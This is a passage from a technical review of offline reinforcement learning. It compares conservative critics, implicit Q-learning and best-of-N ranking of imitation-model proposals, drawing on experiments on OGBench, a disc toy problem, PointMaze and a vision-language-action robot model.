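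The data don't include the outcome of an unseen action, so a selective method has to rely on a further assumption. DOSER relies on its prediction model, which wasn't trained on the action either. This may still be an improvement, because the model predicts only one step ahead and doesn't train on its own estimates, and because the value of a familiar state is better supported than the value of an unfamiliar action. But suppose the data contain only short steps near a ditch, and the model wrongly predicts that a longer step would land the robot on the far side. The far side is familiar and valuable, so the step passes every check even though it makes the robot fall into the ditch.

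The comparison also leaves out the immediate reward. Suppose the best familiar action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 10, while an unseen action earns a reward of -5 and leads to a state worth 10.5. With a discount of 0.9, their true values are 10 and 4.45, but DOSER classifies the unseen action as beneficial and sets its target score to 10.5 times the constant. Leaving out the reward does no harm when rewards hardly depend on the action.

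Other selective methods make different assumptions. An and colleagues' ensemble doesn't penalise an unseen action when its critics agree. This assumes that agreement reflects what the critics have learned from the data, and it fails if they agree only because they extrapolate in the same way. Yao and colleagues' smooth-generalisation method assumes that neighbouring actions have similar values. Wang and colleagues also describe CCVL, which learns critics with different degrees of pessimism and chooses between them during deployment. CCVL can use evidence that the dataset doesn't contain, but it has to act in the environment to collect that evidence.

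### Conservative models for design

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) applied CQL's penalty to design problems. The data are past designs, such as proteins, materials or robot bodies, each with a measured result. A network learns to predict the result, and gradient ascent then changes a design to raise the prediction. There are no later states and no bootstrapping, so any inflated prediction comes from ordinary regression and how the network extrapolates.

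During training, the researchers started from recorded designs and took 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model. They lowered the predictions for the designs this ascent reached and raised those for recorded ones. The final search also takes 50 steps, starting from the best recorded design, so it should stay in the region where training has lowered the predictions. They adjusted α during training, rather than fixing it, so that the designs found by ascent couldn't outscore the recorded ones by more than a set margin, which for continuous designs was half a standard deviation of the recorded results.

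Their theorem, like CQL's, bounds an average. If α is large enough, the average prediction for the designs found by ascent is no higher than their average true result. The proof assumes the true function is smooth and uses an idealised description of neural-network training.

Each method proposed 128 designs for each of seven tasks. Judged by the best of the 128, the conservative model had a normalised average of 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the average prediction of an ensemble, 0.829 for the ensemble's lowest prediction, and 0.750 for a single ordinary model. An ordinary model could do well if the search stopped at the right moment, but its designs soon got worse as the search continued, and offline there is no measurement to show when to stop.

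The median of the 128 designs gives a less flattering picture:

| Task | Best recorded design | Ordinary model | Lowest of an ensemble | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.471 | 0.386 |
| DNA sequence of eight letters | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.645 | 0.497 |
| Ant robot body | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.185 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.746 | 0.885 |
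| Hopper controller (5,126 weights) | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.222 | 0.375 |

On the superconductor and DNA tasks, following the ordinary model beyond the data produced better designs than any recorded. The penalty removed about two-thirds of that gain on the DNA task and all of it on the superconductor task, where the conservative model's median design was slightly worse than the best recorded one. On the two robot bodies and the controller, the ordinary model's median design was far worse than the best recorded one. The conservative model avoided most of that loss on the robot bodies, but its median design for the controller scored only 0.375, compared with 1 for the best recorded design.

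## Ranking candidates drawn from an imitation model: the OGBench experiments

CQL has to score unseen actions during training to push their scores down. Another approach never evaluates the critic on unseen actions during training. When the system acts, a model that imitates the data proposes several candidate actions, and the critic chooses only among those.

### A maximum over recorded actions

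A critic whose targets use the next recorded action learns the value of the recorded behaviour, including its mistakes. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, wanted the value of the best recorded actions instead. Their method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), trains a second network V(s) alongside the critic:

- V(s) minimises the average of |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s)
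- Q(s,a) moves toward r + γ · V(s′)

Both averages use only recorded actions. The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when an action scores below V(s) and 0 otherwise, so actions scoring above V(s) have weight τ and those scoring below have weight 1 − τ. With τ = 0.5, the weights are equal and V(s) is the ordinary mean. A larger τ moves V(s) up toward the scores of the best recorded actions. Statisticians call this value the τ-expectile.

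Suppose one action in a state is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. V(s) then depends on τ and on how often the good action occurs:

| τ | Good action in 10% of records | Good action in 1% of records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V(s) approaches the value of the best action in the support as τ approaches 1. The proof assumes that the networks fit their targets exactly, which gets harder as τ rises. They set τ to 0.7 for the locomotion tasks and 0.9 for AntMaze. A high τ reduced IQL's total return by 16.2 percent in an ablation in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023). *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) still gives 0.7 as the typical setting. At that setting, V(s) is far below the maximum when the good action is rare.

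The method needs two networks because outcomes can be random. If an action leads to a state worth 10 half the time and to one worth 0 otherwise, its average value is 5, but the 0.9 expectile over the outcomes would be 9. IQL takes the expectile over actions only and averages over next states when it updates Q, so it doesn't overrate an action because of a lucky outcome.

In one experiment, the training data came from a small U-shaped maze and consisted of one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. The recorded behaviour's values fell so quickly with distance from the goal that they produced a poor policy, while IQL's values nearly matched the true ones. The D4RL results show the same difference on six AntMaze datasets, where IQL averaged 63, CQL averaged 51, and a method that evaluates the recorded behaviour and then improves on it in a single step averaged 21. On nine locomotion datasets,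 where much of the recorded behaviour is already good, all three methods averaged between 76 and 78.

### From the critic to an action

Kostrikov and colleagues then trained a policy by imitation, weighting each recorded action in proportion to exp(β · (Q(s,a) − V(s))). With β = 3, an action whose Q-value is 1 above V(s) has a weight of about 20, and one whose Q-value is 1 below has a weight of 0.05.

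In *IDQL*, Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023) worked out which policy V(s) describes. It is the behaviour policy with the probability of each action valued above V(s) multiplied by τ, the probability of each action valued below it multiplied by 1 − τ, and the results rescaled to sum to 1. With τ = 0.9 and a good action in 10 percent of the records, this policy takes the good action half the time, which is why the table gives 0.50. Such a policy can have several peaks, but IQL's usual policy is a Gaussian, which has only one. As with TD3+BC's imitation term, the Gaussian may settle on an unrecorded action between two recorded ones, so IQL can still take unseen actions even when it keeps them out of its critic's training.

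Sampling from a flexible imitation model and ranking the samples avoids this. BCQ did something similar but also adjusted each sample toward a higher score. *EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020) removed the adjustment and takes the highest-scoring of N samples, both when computing training targets and when choosing actions.

Sampling five actions was enough to improve greatly on imitation in almost all of the locomotion settings. On the random HalfCheetah data, choosing the best of five random actions at every step raised the return from 0 to about 2,000. But on data that mixed partly trained and expert behaviour, returns tended to fall as the number of samples rose toward 400.

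The choice of imitation model also affected the results. When Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced theirs with a variational autoencoder, the kind of model BCQ used, the policies that ranked samples with a critic became much worse, although the two models performed almost identically without a critic. This is probably because a model's occasional strange samples do little harm when it takes one sample per step, but a critic choosing among many samples will pick the strange ones if it overrates them.

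In EMaQ the critic's targets still depend on the imitation model. IDQL trains an IQL critic on recorded actions and, independently, a diffusion model that imitates those actions, and uses them together only when the system acts. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues first drew the action at random according to the critic's weights, but taking the action with the highest score worked better.

Other researchers also use the critic to train the generator. In *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train the generator partly to raise the critic's score and then also rank its samples. Training a generator this way can make ranking less useful. In *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance*, Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) observe that in online learning the candidates become more alike as the policy concentrates, so the best is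 hardly better than a typical one.

### How far critic-trained actors drift

Lin and colleagues' α sweep showed that a critic can be too conservative. They also argue that offline learning should always keep the generator's training separate from the critic's. When the critic's targets depend on the generator's choices, a generator that shifts toward overrated actions inflates those targets further, and offline learning collects no new data that could correct the error.

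To measure the drift, the researchers trained three diffusion actors for a million steps each on AntSoccer, in which a simulated four-legged robot moves a ball. The first actor only imitated the recorded actions. The second also gave more weight to recorded actions that the critic rated highly, and the third also followed the critic's score directly. The researchers then counted the actions that fell outside a 95 percent boundary around an imitation model's actions, the same kind of boundary used in the α sweep.

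| Actor | Actions outside the 95% region |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.8% |
| Imitation weighted by the critic | 31.3% |
| Imitation plus the critic's score | 16.8% |

About 5 percent of the imitation model's own actions should fall outside the region by construction, so 6.8 percent indicates almost no drift. The critics also tended to give higher scores to the actions outside the region.

The critic-trained actors clearly moved, but the figures don't show how much of the movement was harmful. The region is based on the imitation model rather than the data's true support, so an actor that correctly favours a good but uncommon recorded action will land outside it more often. Any actor trained to raise its score would be expected to have high scores outside the region, and the test did not compare those scores with true values. The test also doesn't isolate the feedback loop between actor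 and critic, because an actor can drift toward the errors of a critic that never changes. Training one actor against a frozen critic and another against a critic that learns from the actor would separate the two explanations.

### Thirty tasks

Lin and colleagues ran their main comparison on OGBench, a collection of offline tasks in which a policy must reach a given goal. They used six environments with five tasks each. Their generator was a flow-matching model, which turns random noise into an action in ten steps. They trained it to imitate, froze it, and trained each critic separately. The critics only ranked the generator's proposals and supplied it with no gradients or weights.

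They tried an IQL critic, a plain Q-learning critic with no special protection against unseen actions, and a "transitive" critic. The transitive critic relies on the fact that the shortest route from A to C is no longer than the shortest route from A to B plus the one from B to C. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Environment | Imitation alone | IQL with its own actor | Ranked by IQL | Ranked by plain Q-learning | Ranked by transitive critic |
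|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze-Large | 25 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 49 |
| HumanoidMaze-Medium | 7 | 19 | 50 | 33 | 61 |
| AntSoccer-Arena | 15 | 78 | 93 | 89 | 74 |
| Cube-Double (arm moving two cubes) | 6 | 67 | 79 | 61 | 26 |
| Scene-Play (arm with several objects) | 31 | 64 | 71 | 58 | 78 |
| Puzzle-4x4 (arm solving a button puzzle) | 1 | 28 | 84 | 87 | 54 |

With the IQL critic, ranking raised the mean success rate from 47.89 to 68.49 percent. IQL never uses the actor's choices in its critic's targets, so the loop described above doesn't arise, and the gain must come from using the same kind of critic in a better way.

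Ranking by plain Q-learning averaged 61.5 percent. It beat IQL with IQL's own actor in four of the six environments, so a critic with no defence against unseen actions can still rank imitated ones usefully. But ranking by the IQL critic did better than ranking by plain Q-learning in four of the six. Plain Q-learning ranking never succeeded on three of the five HumanoidMaze tasks, and succeeded 76 and 88 percent of the time on the other two.

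The way N was chosen favours the ranking methods somewhat. For the IQL and transitive critics, the researchers tried six values of N on each task and kept the one with the best average. This needs no retraining, but it needs trials in the environment, which a strictly offline system couldn't run. On three of the AntMaze tasks, the best N for the IQL critic was 1, so the critic had no effect. The reported success rates on those tasks were 11, 5 and 15 percent, compared with 24, 12 and 17 percent for imitation alone. With only one candidate, the ranking method should be the same policy as imitation alone, so differences of this size can arise from the evaluation itself.

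Some jointly trained actors did better than every ranked policy. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns to recognise the future states that follow an action, reached 88 percent success on AntMaze-Large and 69 percent on HumanoidMaze with its own actor, but almost never succeeded on Puzzle-4x4. Using a critic to rank candidates from a frozen generator has also failed badly on a robot model, so the OGBench gains may not carry over to larger systems.

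### More candidates

The sweeps over N show how much ranking contributes and where it starts to fail. These are success rates in percent:

| N | Cube-Double, IQL critic | Cube-Double, transitive critic | Puzzle-4x4, IQL critic | Puzzle-4x4, IQL critic and critic-trained actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 32 |
| 2 | 69 | 19 | 32 | 64 |
| 4 | 77 | 26 | 64 | 72 |
| 8 | 69 | 19 | 76 | 65 |
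| 16 | 69 | 12 | 78 | 69 |
| 32 | 62 | 11 | 76 | 66 |

On Cube-Double, one extra candidate raised success from 5 to 69 percent. Drawing 32 candidates and choosing one at random gave only 7 percent, so the improvement came from the critic's ranking.

Such a jump is plausible when a task requires many good decisions in a row. Suppose a task needs 20 good decisions, and each sample is good with probability 0.85. A policy that takes one sample per step succeeds 4 percent of the time. If a perfect critic picks the better of two samples, a step fails only when both are bad, and the success rate rises to 63 percent. With four samples, it is 99 percent.

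Success on Cube-Double fell by 15 points between N = 4 and N = 32, whereas a perfect critic would never do worse with more candidates. Normally distributed noise of equal size on every score would only slow the improvement from adding candidates, so some candidates probably have larger errors than others. Lin and colleagues suggest that a larger sample contains more out-of-distribution actions, which the critic overrates. They didn't check the chosen actions' scores against their true values, and a critic that consistently misranks actions well covered by its training data could produce the same decline.

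The results in the last column weaken the case for freezing the generator. Ranking samples from IQL's critic-trained actor raised success on the puzzle from 32 to 72 percent. Ranking samples from the frozen generator raised it to 78 percent, but the standard deviations are 8 to 11 points. Most of the gain over the original policy therefore came from ranking, and only a small and uncertain part came from training the generator without the critic.

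### Is the critic the bottleneck?

A policy can fail because its critic is wrong, because it makes poor use of a good critic, or because it reaches states where it has not learned what to do. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, argue that the last two causes often matter more than the first.

They trained critics without any involvement from an actor and then extracted policies from the same critics in different ways. They also varied separately how much data the critic and the policy received. This took 15,488 runs in eight environments. Some of the scores with IQL critics, averaged over all amounts of data, were:

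| Task | Weighted imitation | Critic's gradient plus imitation | Imitate, then rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Large AntMaze, goal given | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Large AntMaze, D4RL | 12 | 17 | 24 |

The gradient method, a relative of TD3+BC, matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. Weighted imitation can only copy recorded actions, and a few of them may dominate because an action with weight e^10 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e^2. In the large D4RL AntMaze, unlike in most settings, the choice of critic mattered more than the choice of extraction method.

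To study unfamiliar states, Park and colleagues compared IQL policies with near-optimal ones on recorded states, on held-out states from the same data, and on the states the IQL policies reached. They then let the IQL policies keep learning by interaction. In many tasks, these policies became more accurate only on the states they reached, and accuracy on those states predicted performance best. Park and colleagues conclude that offline methods may already choose actions nearly as well as they can in familiar states.

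This result doesn't rule out errors in the critic, which also has little data in unfamiliar states and may be pushing the policy toward bad actions there. But moving each action slightly along the critic's gradient while the policy ran, with no further training, improved performance on many tasks, which suggests that the critic's scores were still useful.

Lin and colleagues' results on OGBench support the claim about extraction. IQL's critics contained enough information for a 68 percent success rate, but the original actor achieved 48 percent.

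The OGBench experiments don't settle which extraction method is best. Park and colleagues recommend the gradient method and usually found ranking worse. Ranking beat the original IQL actor in the OGBench paper, but the paper doesn't state that actor's training objective, so it's unclear whether it used the recommended method or a weaker one. The transitive critic allows a more direct comparison because its original actor follows the critic's gradient. That actor averaged 51 percent and ranking averaged 57 percent, with ties in two environments. Ranking therefore has a modest advantage on these tasks, perhaps because the flow-matching generator proposes better candidates.

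The choice of critic also mattered in these experiments. With the generator frozen, changing only the critic moved success between 26 and 79 percent on Cube-Double and between 33 and 61 percent on HumanoidMaze. Averaged over the six environments, the best critic was 11 points ahead of the worst. Better extraction gained 21 points with IQL and 6 with the transitive critic, so neither the critic nor the extraction method always matters more. Lin and colleagues didn't measure performance separately on unfamiliar states. In a state unlike any it was trained on, an imitation model can propose actions the training data doesn't support, even when the model is frozen.

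### When the best action is rare or missing

Ranking can choose a good action only if the generator proposes it. For an action that makes up a share p of the proposals, the chance of at least one appearance among N candidates is 1 − (1 − p)^N:

| Share of proposals | Chance with N = 4 | Chance with N = 32 | N needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 97% | 29 |
| 1% | 4% | 28% | 299 |
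| 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% | 2,995 |

Ghasemipour and colleagues turn this into a bound on the loss in value, which is at most Δ · γ/(1−γ). Here γ is the discount factor, and Δ is the value of the best supported action minus the average value of the best among N samples, taken in the state where this difference is largest. If the best action is worth 1, the others are worth 0, and each sample has a 1 percent chance (p) of being the best action, Δ is 0.72 at N = 32. At a discount of 0.99, the multiplier γ/(1−γ) is 99, so the bound allows a large loss, though it assumes the worst case at every step.

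Raising N, the number of candidates sampled, does not reliably help when good actions are rare. Suppose the generator proposes a good action 1 percent of the time and a worthless action equally often, and the critic scores the worthless one above everything else. With 299 candidates, each action has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once, and the critic picks the worthless one whenever it appears. Extra sampling helps with rare actions only if the critic can tell the good ones from the bad, and it has little training data on either.

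The IQL critic also passes little of a rare action's value back to earlier states. In the expectile example, a good action worth 1 that appears in 1 percent of the records contributes only 0.08 to V(s) at τ = 0.9. Lin and colleagues use this effect to explain why plain Q-learning did so well on the puzzle. But when both critics ranked proposals from the same generator, plain Q-learning led by only 87 to 84 percent, which is within the variation between runs.

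If the generator never proposes the best action, ranking cannot find it. A policy that follows the critic's gradient can reach that action, but it may instead reach one the critic overrates. On Park and colleagues' exploratory Walker data, the gradient method scored 191 and ranking scored 140. The data were varied, so the critic's gradient was probably more reliable than it would be on narrow expert data. Some of the gap may also come from good actions that were in the data but too rare for the generator to propose.

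More varied data would help with both rare and missing actions. Park and colleagues added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions while collecting data for two tasks. The noisier datasets contained worse actions but covered more states, and IQL generally learned better policies from them. The researchers advise people collecting data to prioritize coverage over expert quality, especially around the states that a good policy would visit.

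## Best-of-N selection measured against exact values

The decline on Cube-Double with larger N could have come from overrated actions outside the data or from misranked actions inside it. *Good Rankers, Bad Objectives* (Singh and Aphale, 2026) sets up a problem in which a formula gives the true value of every action and the data have an exact boundary.

### Data inside a disc

An agent stands at a point on a plane and tries to reach a goal, which is another point. Its action is a step, so action a takes it from s to s + a. The value of an action is minus the distance that then remains to the goal g:

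Q*(s,a,g) = −‖s + a − g‖

The best step lands on the goal and is worth 0. A step that lands half a unit away is worth −0.5.

Steps can range from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, but all 20,000 steps in the data lie inside a disc of radius 0.4. Half of them head toward the goal, and the rest are spread evenly over the disc. In the 200 test cases, the agent starts at the origin and the goal is at most 0.24 away, so the best step is always well inside the disc.

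The candidates come from a normal distribution centred on the agent, with a standard deviation of 0.48 in each coordinate. About 71 percent of them fall outside the disc, so a pool of 256 has roughly 75 candidates inside the disc. All the critics rank the same pools.

### Three contrastive critics and one trained on values

A contrastive critic learns which goals tend to follow an action. One network turns the state and action into a list of numbers φ, and another turns the goal into a list ψ of the same length. The score is their inner product, φ·ψ. Training raises the score for the goal recorded with the action and lowers it for goals from other records. Training never uses a distance or step count as a target.

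The inner product equals |φ| · |ψ| · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors φ and ψ. The raw critic uses the whole product, so an unfamiliar action can score highly just because |φ| is large. Suppose |ψ| = 1. A good step with |φ| = 2 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 1.8, while a bad one with |φ| = 6 and a cosine of 0.4 scores 2.4. The cosine critic uses only cos θ, which can't exceed 1, and would rank these two steps correctly. The hybrid critic also selects by the cosine, but an extra training term pushes its networks toward consistency with values.

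The fourth critic feeds the state, action and goal into one network and trains on value targets, like most of the critics described so far.

### Regret and choices outside the data

With N = 256, the results were:

| Selection by | Average regret | Choices outside the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.570 | 71% |
| Value-trained critic | 0.078 | 1% |
| Raw contrastive critic | 0.978 | 94% |
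| Cosine critic | 0.644 | 60% |
| Hybrid critic | 0.856 | 78% |

The off-support rate is the share of choices that fall outside the data, and it is hard to interpret without the rate for random picks. The cosine critic's rate was 60 percent, which is lower than the random rate and so does not show a preference for unfamiliar steps. The critic still had higher regret than a random pick, so a lower off-support rate does not guarantee better choices.

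The raw critic's failure comes mainly from steps outside the data. Its average regret was 0.978, but no step inside the disc can land more than 0.64 from the goal.

The test probably makes the value-trained critic look better than it is. The goal is near the centre of the disc, so at the edge the true value falls outward in every direction. Networks tend to extrapolate linearly, which here would lower the scores of steps outside the disc. The result is weaker evidence about problems where value is still rising at the edge of the data.

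Increasing N never lowers the highest score in the pool, because the current winner stays in it. But the winner's true value can fall, and it did with all three contrastive critics. The same pattern also appears when a reward model picks language-model answers. With N = 1 the critic has no influence, so the random row serves as the baseline. The raw critic's pick from 256 candidates landed about 0.41 further from the goal than a single random candidate would have.

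An earlier version of the paper reported a regret of 0.927 and an off-support rate of 93 percent for the cosine critic in the same setting, so that critic's exact figures are less reliable. The value-trained critic's figures hardly changed between versions.

### How few bad candidates it takes

Suppose a fraction p of the generator's candidates is bad, but the critic scores them above everything else. The critic then picks a bad candidate whenever the pool contains one. By the same formula as for a rare good action, the probability of that with N independent candidates is

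1 − (1 − p)^N

If an event has probability p = 0.01 in each independent sample, the chance that it occurs at least once is 15 percent at N = 16, 47 percent at N = 64 and 92 percent at N = 256. With p = 0.001, the chance is 23 percent at N = 256.

The choice costs something only if the pool also contains a good candidate, which fails to happen with probability p^N. If good candidates are worth at least q_good and bad ones q_bad, the average regret is at least

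(q_good − q_bad) · (1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N)

For values of 1 and 0 and p = 0.01, regret at N = 256 is at least 0.92, even if the critic ranks all the good candidates perfectly.

Capping the score doesn't help either, because a bad candidate only has to outscore the others in its pool. In the low-value choices Singh and Aphale examined on OGBench, the winning cosine scores had negative medians, far below the cap of 1.

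### Good retrieval and poor ranking

Researchers often test contrastive critics by retrieval. Given a recorded state and action, the critic scores two goals, one that the agent reached later in the same trajectory and one from a different trajectory. Retrieval accuracy is the chance that the reached goal scores higher, so guessing gives 0.5. On eight OGBench tasks, the raw and cosine critics scored between 0.961 and 1.000.

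The researchers also tested how well critics rank actions in a maze. No formula gives the true values there, so they used the average of three separately trained value networks as the reference. They took 1,500 state-goal pairs from PointMaze and, for each pair, drew 64 actions from a diffusion model that imitates the data. They then compared each critic's ranking with the reference ranking on the 688 pairs where the reference values differed clearly between actions.

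Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if they agree on every pair of actions and 0 if they agree on half. Normalised regret is 0 for the best candidate in the pool and 1 for an average one.

| PointMaze critic | Retrieval accuracy | Kendall's τ for actions | Normalised regret, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw contrastive | 0.967 | 0.401 | 0.670 |
| Cosine | 0.961 | 0.232 | 1.146 |
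| Hybrid | 0.919 | 0.368 | 0.782 |
| Value-trained | 0.889 | 0.907 | 0.035 |

The cosine critic was the worst at picking good actions, but by a wide margin the best at ranking them. It put about 62 percent of action pairs in the right order, yet its top choice was worse than an average candidate. Selection uses only the top of the ranking, where the critic's errors were evidently worse than elsewhere.

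Retrieval keeps the action fixed and compares goals, while selection keeps the goal fixed and compares actions. Suppose a critic gives these scores:

| Action | Goal in the next room | Goal across the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Step left | 5 | −5 |
| Step right | 6 | −6 |

If the agent went on to the next room after either step, the critic passes both retrieval tests. But if stepping left gets there sooner, the critic picks the wrong action. A critic could even retrieve well without using the action at all, because the state alone shows that a distant goal is unlikely.

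Harder retrieval questions didn't solve this, because the contrastive critics still looked better. When the researchers took the wrong goal from a trajectory that passed close to the same state, accuracy on PointMaze fell to 0.671 for the raw critic and 0.514 for the value-trained critic.

A perfectly trained contrastive critic of this kind would rank actions correctly, because its score would rise with the probability that the goal follows the action. The trained critics ranked actions less accurately. One likely reason is that the loss is already small once the critic separates reached goals from unrelated ones, so training does little to improve how it scores the finer differences between actions.

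With some contrastive losses, scores for different actions may also not be comparable. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Arrive and Survive* that InfoNCE, which trains a critic to identify which goal in a batch belongs to an action, doesn't change if every score for that action rises by the same amount. Scores can be compared across actions only if training also limits these offsets. Singh and Aphale used a loss computed separately for each pair of action and goal, so such offsets don't explain their results.

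A well-trained contrastive score can also leave out part of the value. Li and colleagues show that the usual training gives an action the same total weight whether the robot falls after ten steps or survives for hundreds. With a discount of 0.99, however, those ten steps make up less than 10 percent of the discounted future.

### Separating the training signal from the network

The value-trained critic differed from the others in two ways. It learned from values, and its single network could combine the action and goal more flexibly than an inner product can. To separate these effects, Singh and Aphale trained both kinds of network in both ways on PointMaze. Each cell gives Kendall's τ, with normalised regret in brackets:

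| Training signal | Inner product of two networks | One joint network |
|---|---|---|
| Which goals follow | 0.41 (0.66) | 0.46 (0.56) |
| Values | 0.70 (0.33) | 0.90 (0.04) |

Changing the training signal helped more than changing the network, and both value-trained critics beat both contrastive ones. The joint network also helped, mostly when trained on values.

The judge is from the same family of value networks as the value-trained critic, so it may favour critics trained that way. The value-trained critic also did better on the disc problem, which needs no judge, but that experiment lacked the matched comparison of networks. Neither experiment shows that bootstrapped targets are necessary. Values measure how good an action is, while the contrastive labels record only whether a goal followed, and other graded labels might work equally well.

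Limiting the score to the cosine had opposite effects in the two settings. In the disc problem it cut regret from 0.978 to 0.644, because it removed some of the score inflation outside the data. On PointMaze it raised normalised regret from 0.670 to 1.146. Singh and Aphale attribute this increase to losing the information in the scale of the scores, although the length of φ on its own had almost no correlation with progress toward the goal. The PointMaze candidates come from an imitation model and stay within the data, so the errors there are mostly wrong orderings, which a support constraint wouldn't fix.

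### What the choices cost when executed

The researchers also tested the chosen actions in the simulator. They restored a recorded state, executed one chosen action, and let the same imitation policy continue for up to 300 steps. The return was 0.99^T if the agent reached the goal at step T, and 0 if it never did.

Averaged over 102 PointMaze queries, selecting a candidate with a critic instead of at random changed the return by between −0.001 and +0.012, depending on the critic. The value-trained critic beat the cosine critic by 0.013 (95 percent interval 0.006 to 0.020) and the hybrid by 0.007 (0.001 to 0.014). It beat the raw critic by 0.005, but the interval included zero, despite the large gap in τ. For a goal about 30 steps away, a gain of 0.013 means arriving a little under two steps sooner.

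Small differences are unsurprising when the critic chooses only one action, because the imitation policy can make up for a poor step. In the earlier version of the paper, the critic chose every action on PointMaze from candidates made by adding noise to imitated actions. Success with the value-trained critic fell from 36 percent at N = 1 to 0 at N = 64. One step toward a distant goal changes the true value by only about 1 percent, so small errors in the scores can decide the ranking. Singh and Aphale don't count this as evidence that the critic was badly calibrated, but it shows that maximising the scores of the best ranker in their tests can lower success with some generators. In the OGBench experiments, where a frozen model proposed only imitated actions, ranking at every step usually helped.

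### When the judge is unreliable

Before looking at the critics' scores, the researchers set a reliability test for the judge. In each pool, the spread between the judge's high and low values had to be more than twice the typical uncertainty among its three networks. To qualify, a task needed at least half of its queries, and at least 100, to meet this condition, either overall or within one range of goal distances. The three networks' rankings also had to have an average correlation of at least 0.70.

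| Task | Best share of queries that passed | Agreement between the networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 56.0% | 0.88 | Accepted |
| AntMaze | 27.2% | 0.55 | Rejected |
| HumanoidMaze | 4.6% | 0.42 | Rejected |

PointMaze qualified only because of its far goals. The value-trained critic's lead also held on all 1,500 queries. The researchers left out AntSoccer because they had no suitable generator for it and because the value network they would have used as a judge succeeded only about 5 percent of the time.

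Executed returns did not settle whether contrastive critics rank actions badly on the rejected tasks. On AntMaze, the intervals extended about 0.026 either side of each estimate, too wide to exclude an effect as large as the one on PointMaze. HumanoidMaze had more queries and narrower intervals, and the return from every critic's choice was within 0.002 of a random candidate's. The evidence that contrastive critics rank actions badly therefore comes only from the disc problem and PointMaze.

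### What to measure before a critic selects

An evaluation has to compare different actions for the same state and goal. Singh and Aphale also measured how well scores tracked progress across a mixture of states and goals, and the value-trained critic did far better there too. But when they subtracted each query's average score, the correlation fell to about 0.01 for every critic. The mixed test had measured whether scores were comparable between situations, which doesn't matter when choosing an action within a single situation.

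A best-of-N test also needs candidates that differ in outcome. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) restored 48 states of a simulated robot and executed 16 candidates from each. Only six states had both successes and failures, so no ranking could have changed the result in the other 42. Random choice succeeded 68.9 percent of the time, choice by the model's own value estimate succeeded 66.7 percent of the time, and a perfect choice would have succeeded 79.2 percent of the time. Without the random and perfect rates, a reader couldn't tell whether the 66.7 percent reflected a poor critic or candidates with similar outcomes.

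A critic can misorder many pairs of actions and still improve the choice of action. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a critic on household tasks in a text-based simulator. It ordered only 57 percent of action pairs correctly, but choosing the action with the highest-valued next state raised success to 70.4 percent, compared with 56.9 percent for a majority vote among the same candidates. Many of its mistakes were between actions of similar value. Where one action always succeeded and the other never did, it ranked 11 of 12 pairs correctly. Regret captures this difference because it weights each mistake by the value lost. The critic's task was also easier than most, since it scored the state that each action actually led to.

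Finally, the test needs to use the same generator and the same N as the deployed system. If a check of 1,000 random candidates finds no bad one that the critic overrates, we can be 95 percent confident only that such candidates make up less than about 0.3 percent of the total. At a rate of 0.3 percent, 54 percent of pools of 256 candidates would still contain at least one.

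## Robot policies steered by a critic at run time

Many robotics researchers now start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. These models learn by imitating demonstrations, so their training does little to favour the better of two familiar movements. A critic can steer the model toward the better one while the robot runs, without changing the model's weights. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of doing this. With one of them, best-of-N selection, a model that had worked well performed very badly.

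### The MolmoAct2 collapse

The model was MolmoAct2, which has 5.5 billion parameters. It proposes a chunk of ten movements, and the robot carries out all ten before the model proposes the next chunk. The tests used LIBERO-Pro, a benchmark with four suites of ten simulated robot-arm tasks each. The researchers ran 500 trials per suite under five visual conditions.

MolmoAct2 succeeded in 75.0 percent of trials on its own. When a critic picked the best of four of its proposals at each decision, it succeeded in 4.3 percent. Larger pools made this worse, while the critic's predicted gain (the score of the chosen chunk minus the pool's average score) kept rising:

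| Suite | Success alone | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | Predicted gain at N = 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.224, 0.344, 0.446 |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.218, 0.309, 0.359 |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.253, 0.363, 0.438 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.105, 0.137, 0.166 |

The visual changes were not to blame. Under the "Clean" condition, success fell from 97.2 to 8.2 percent.

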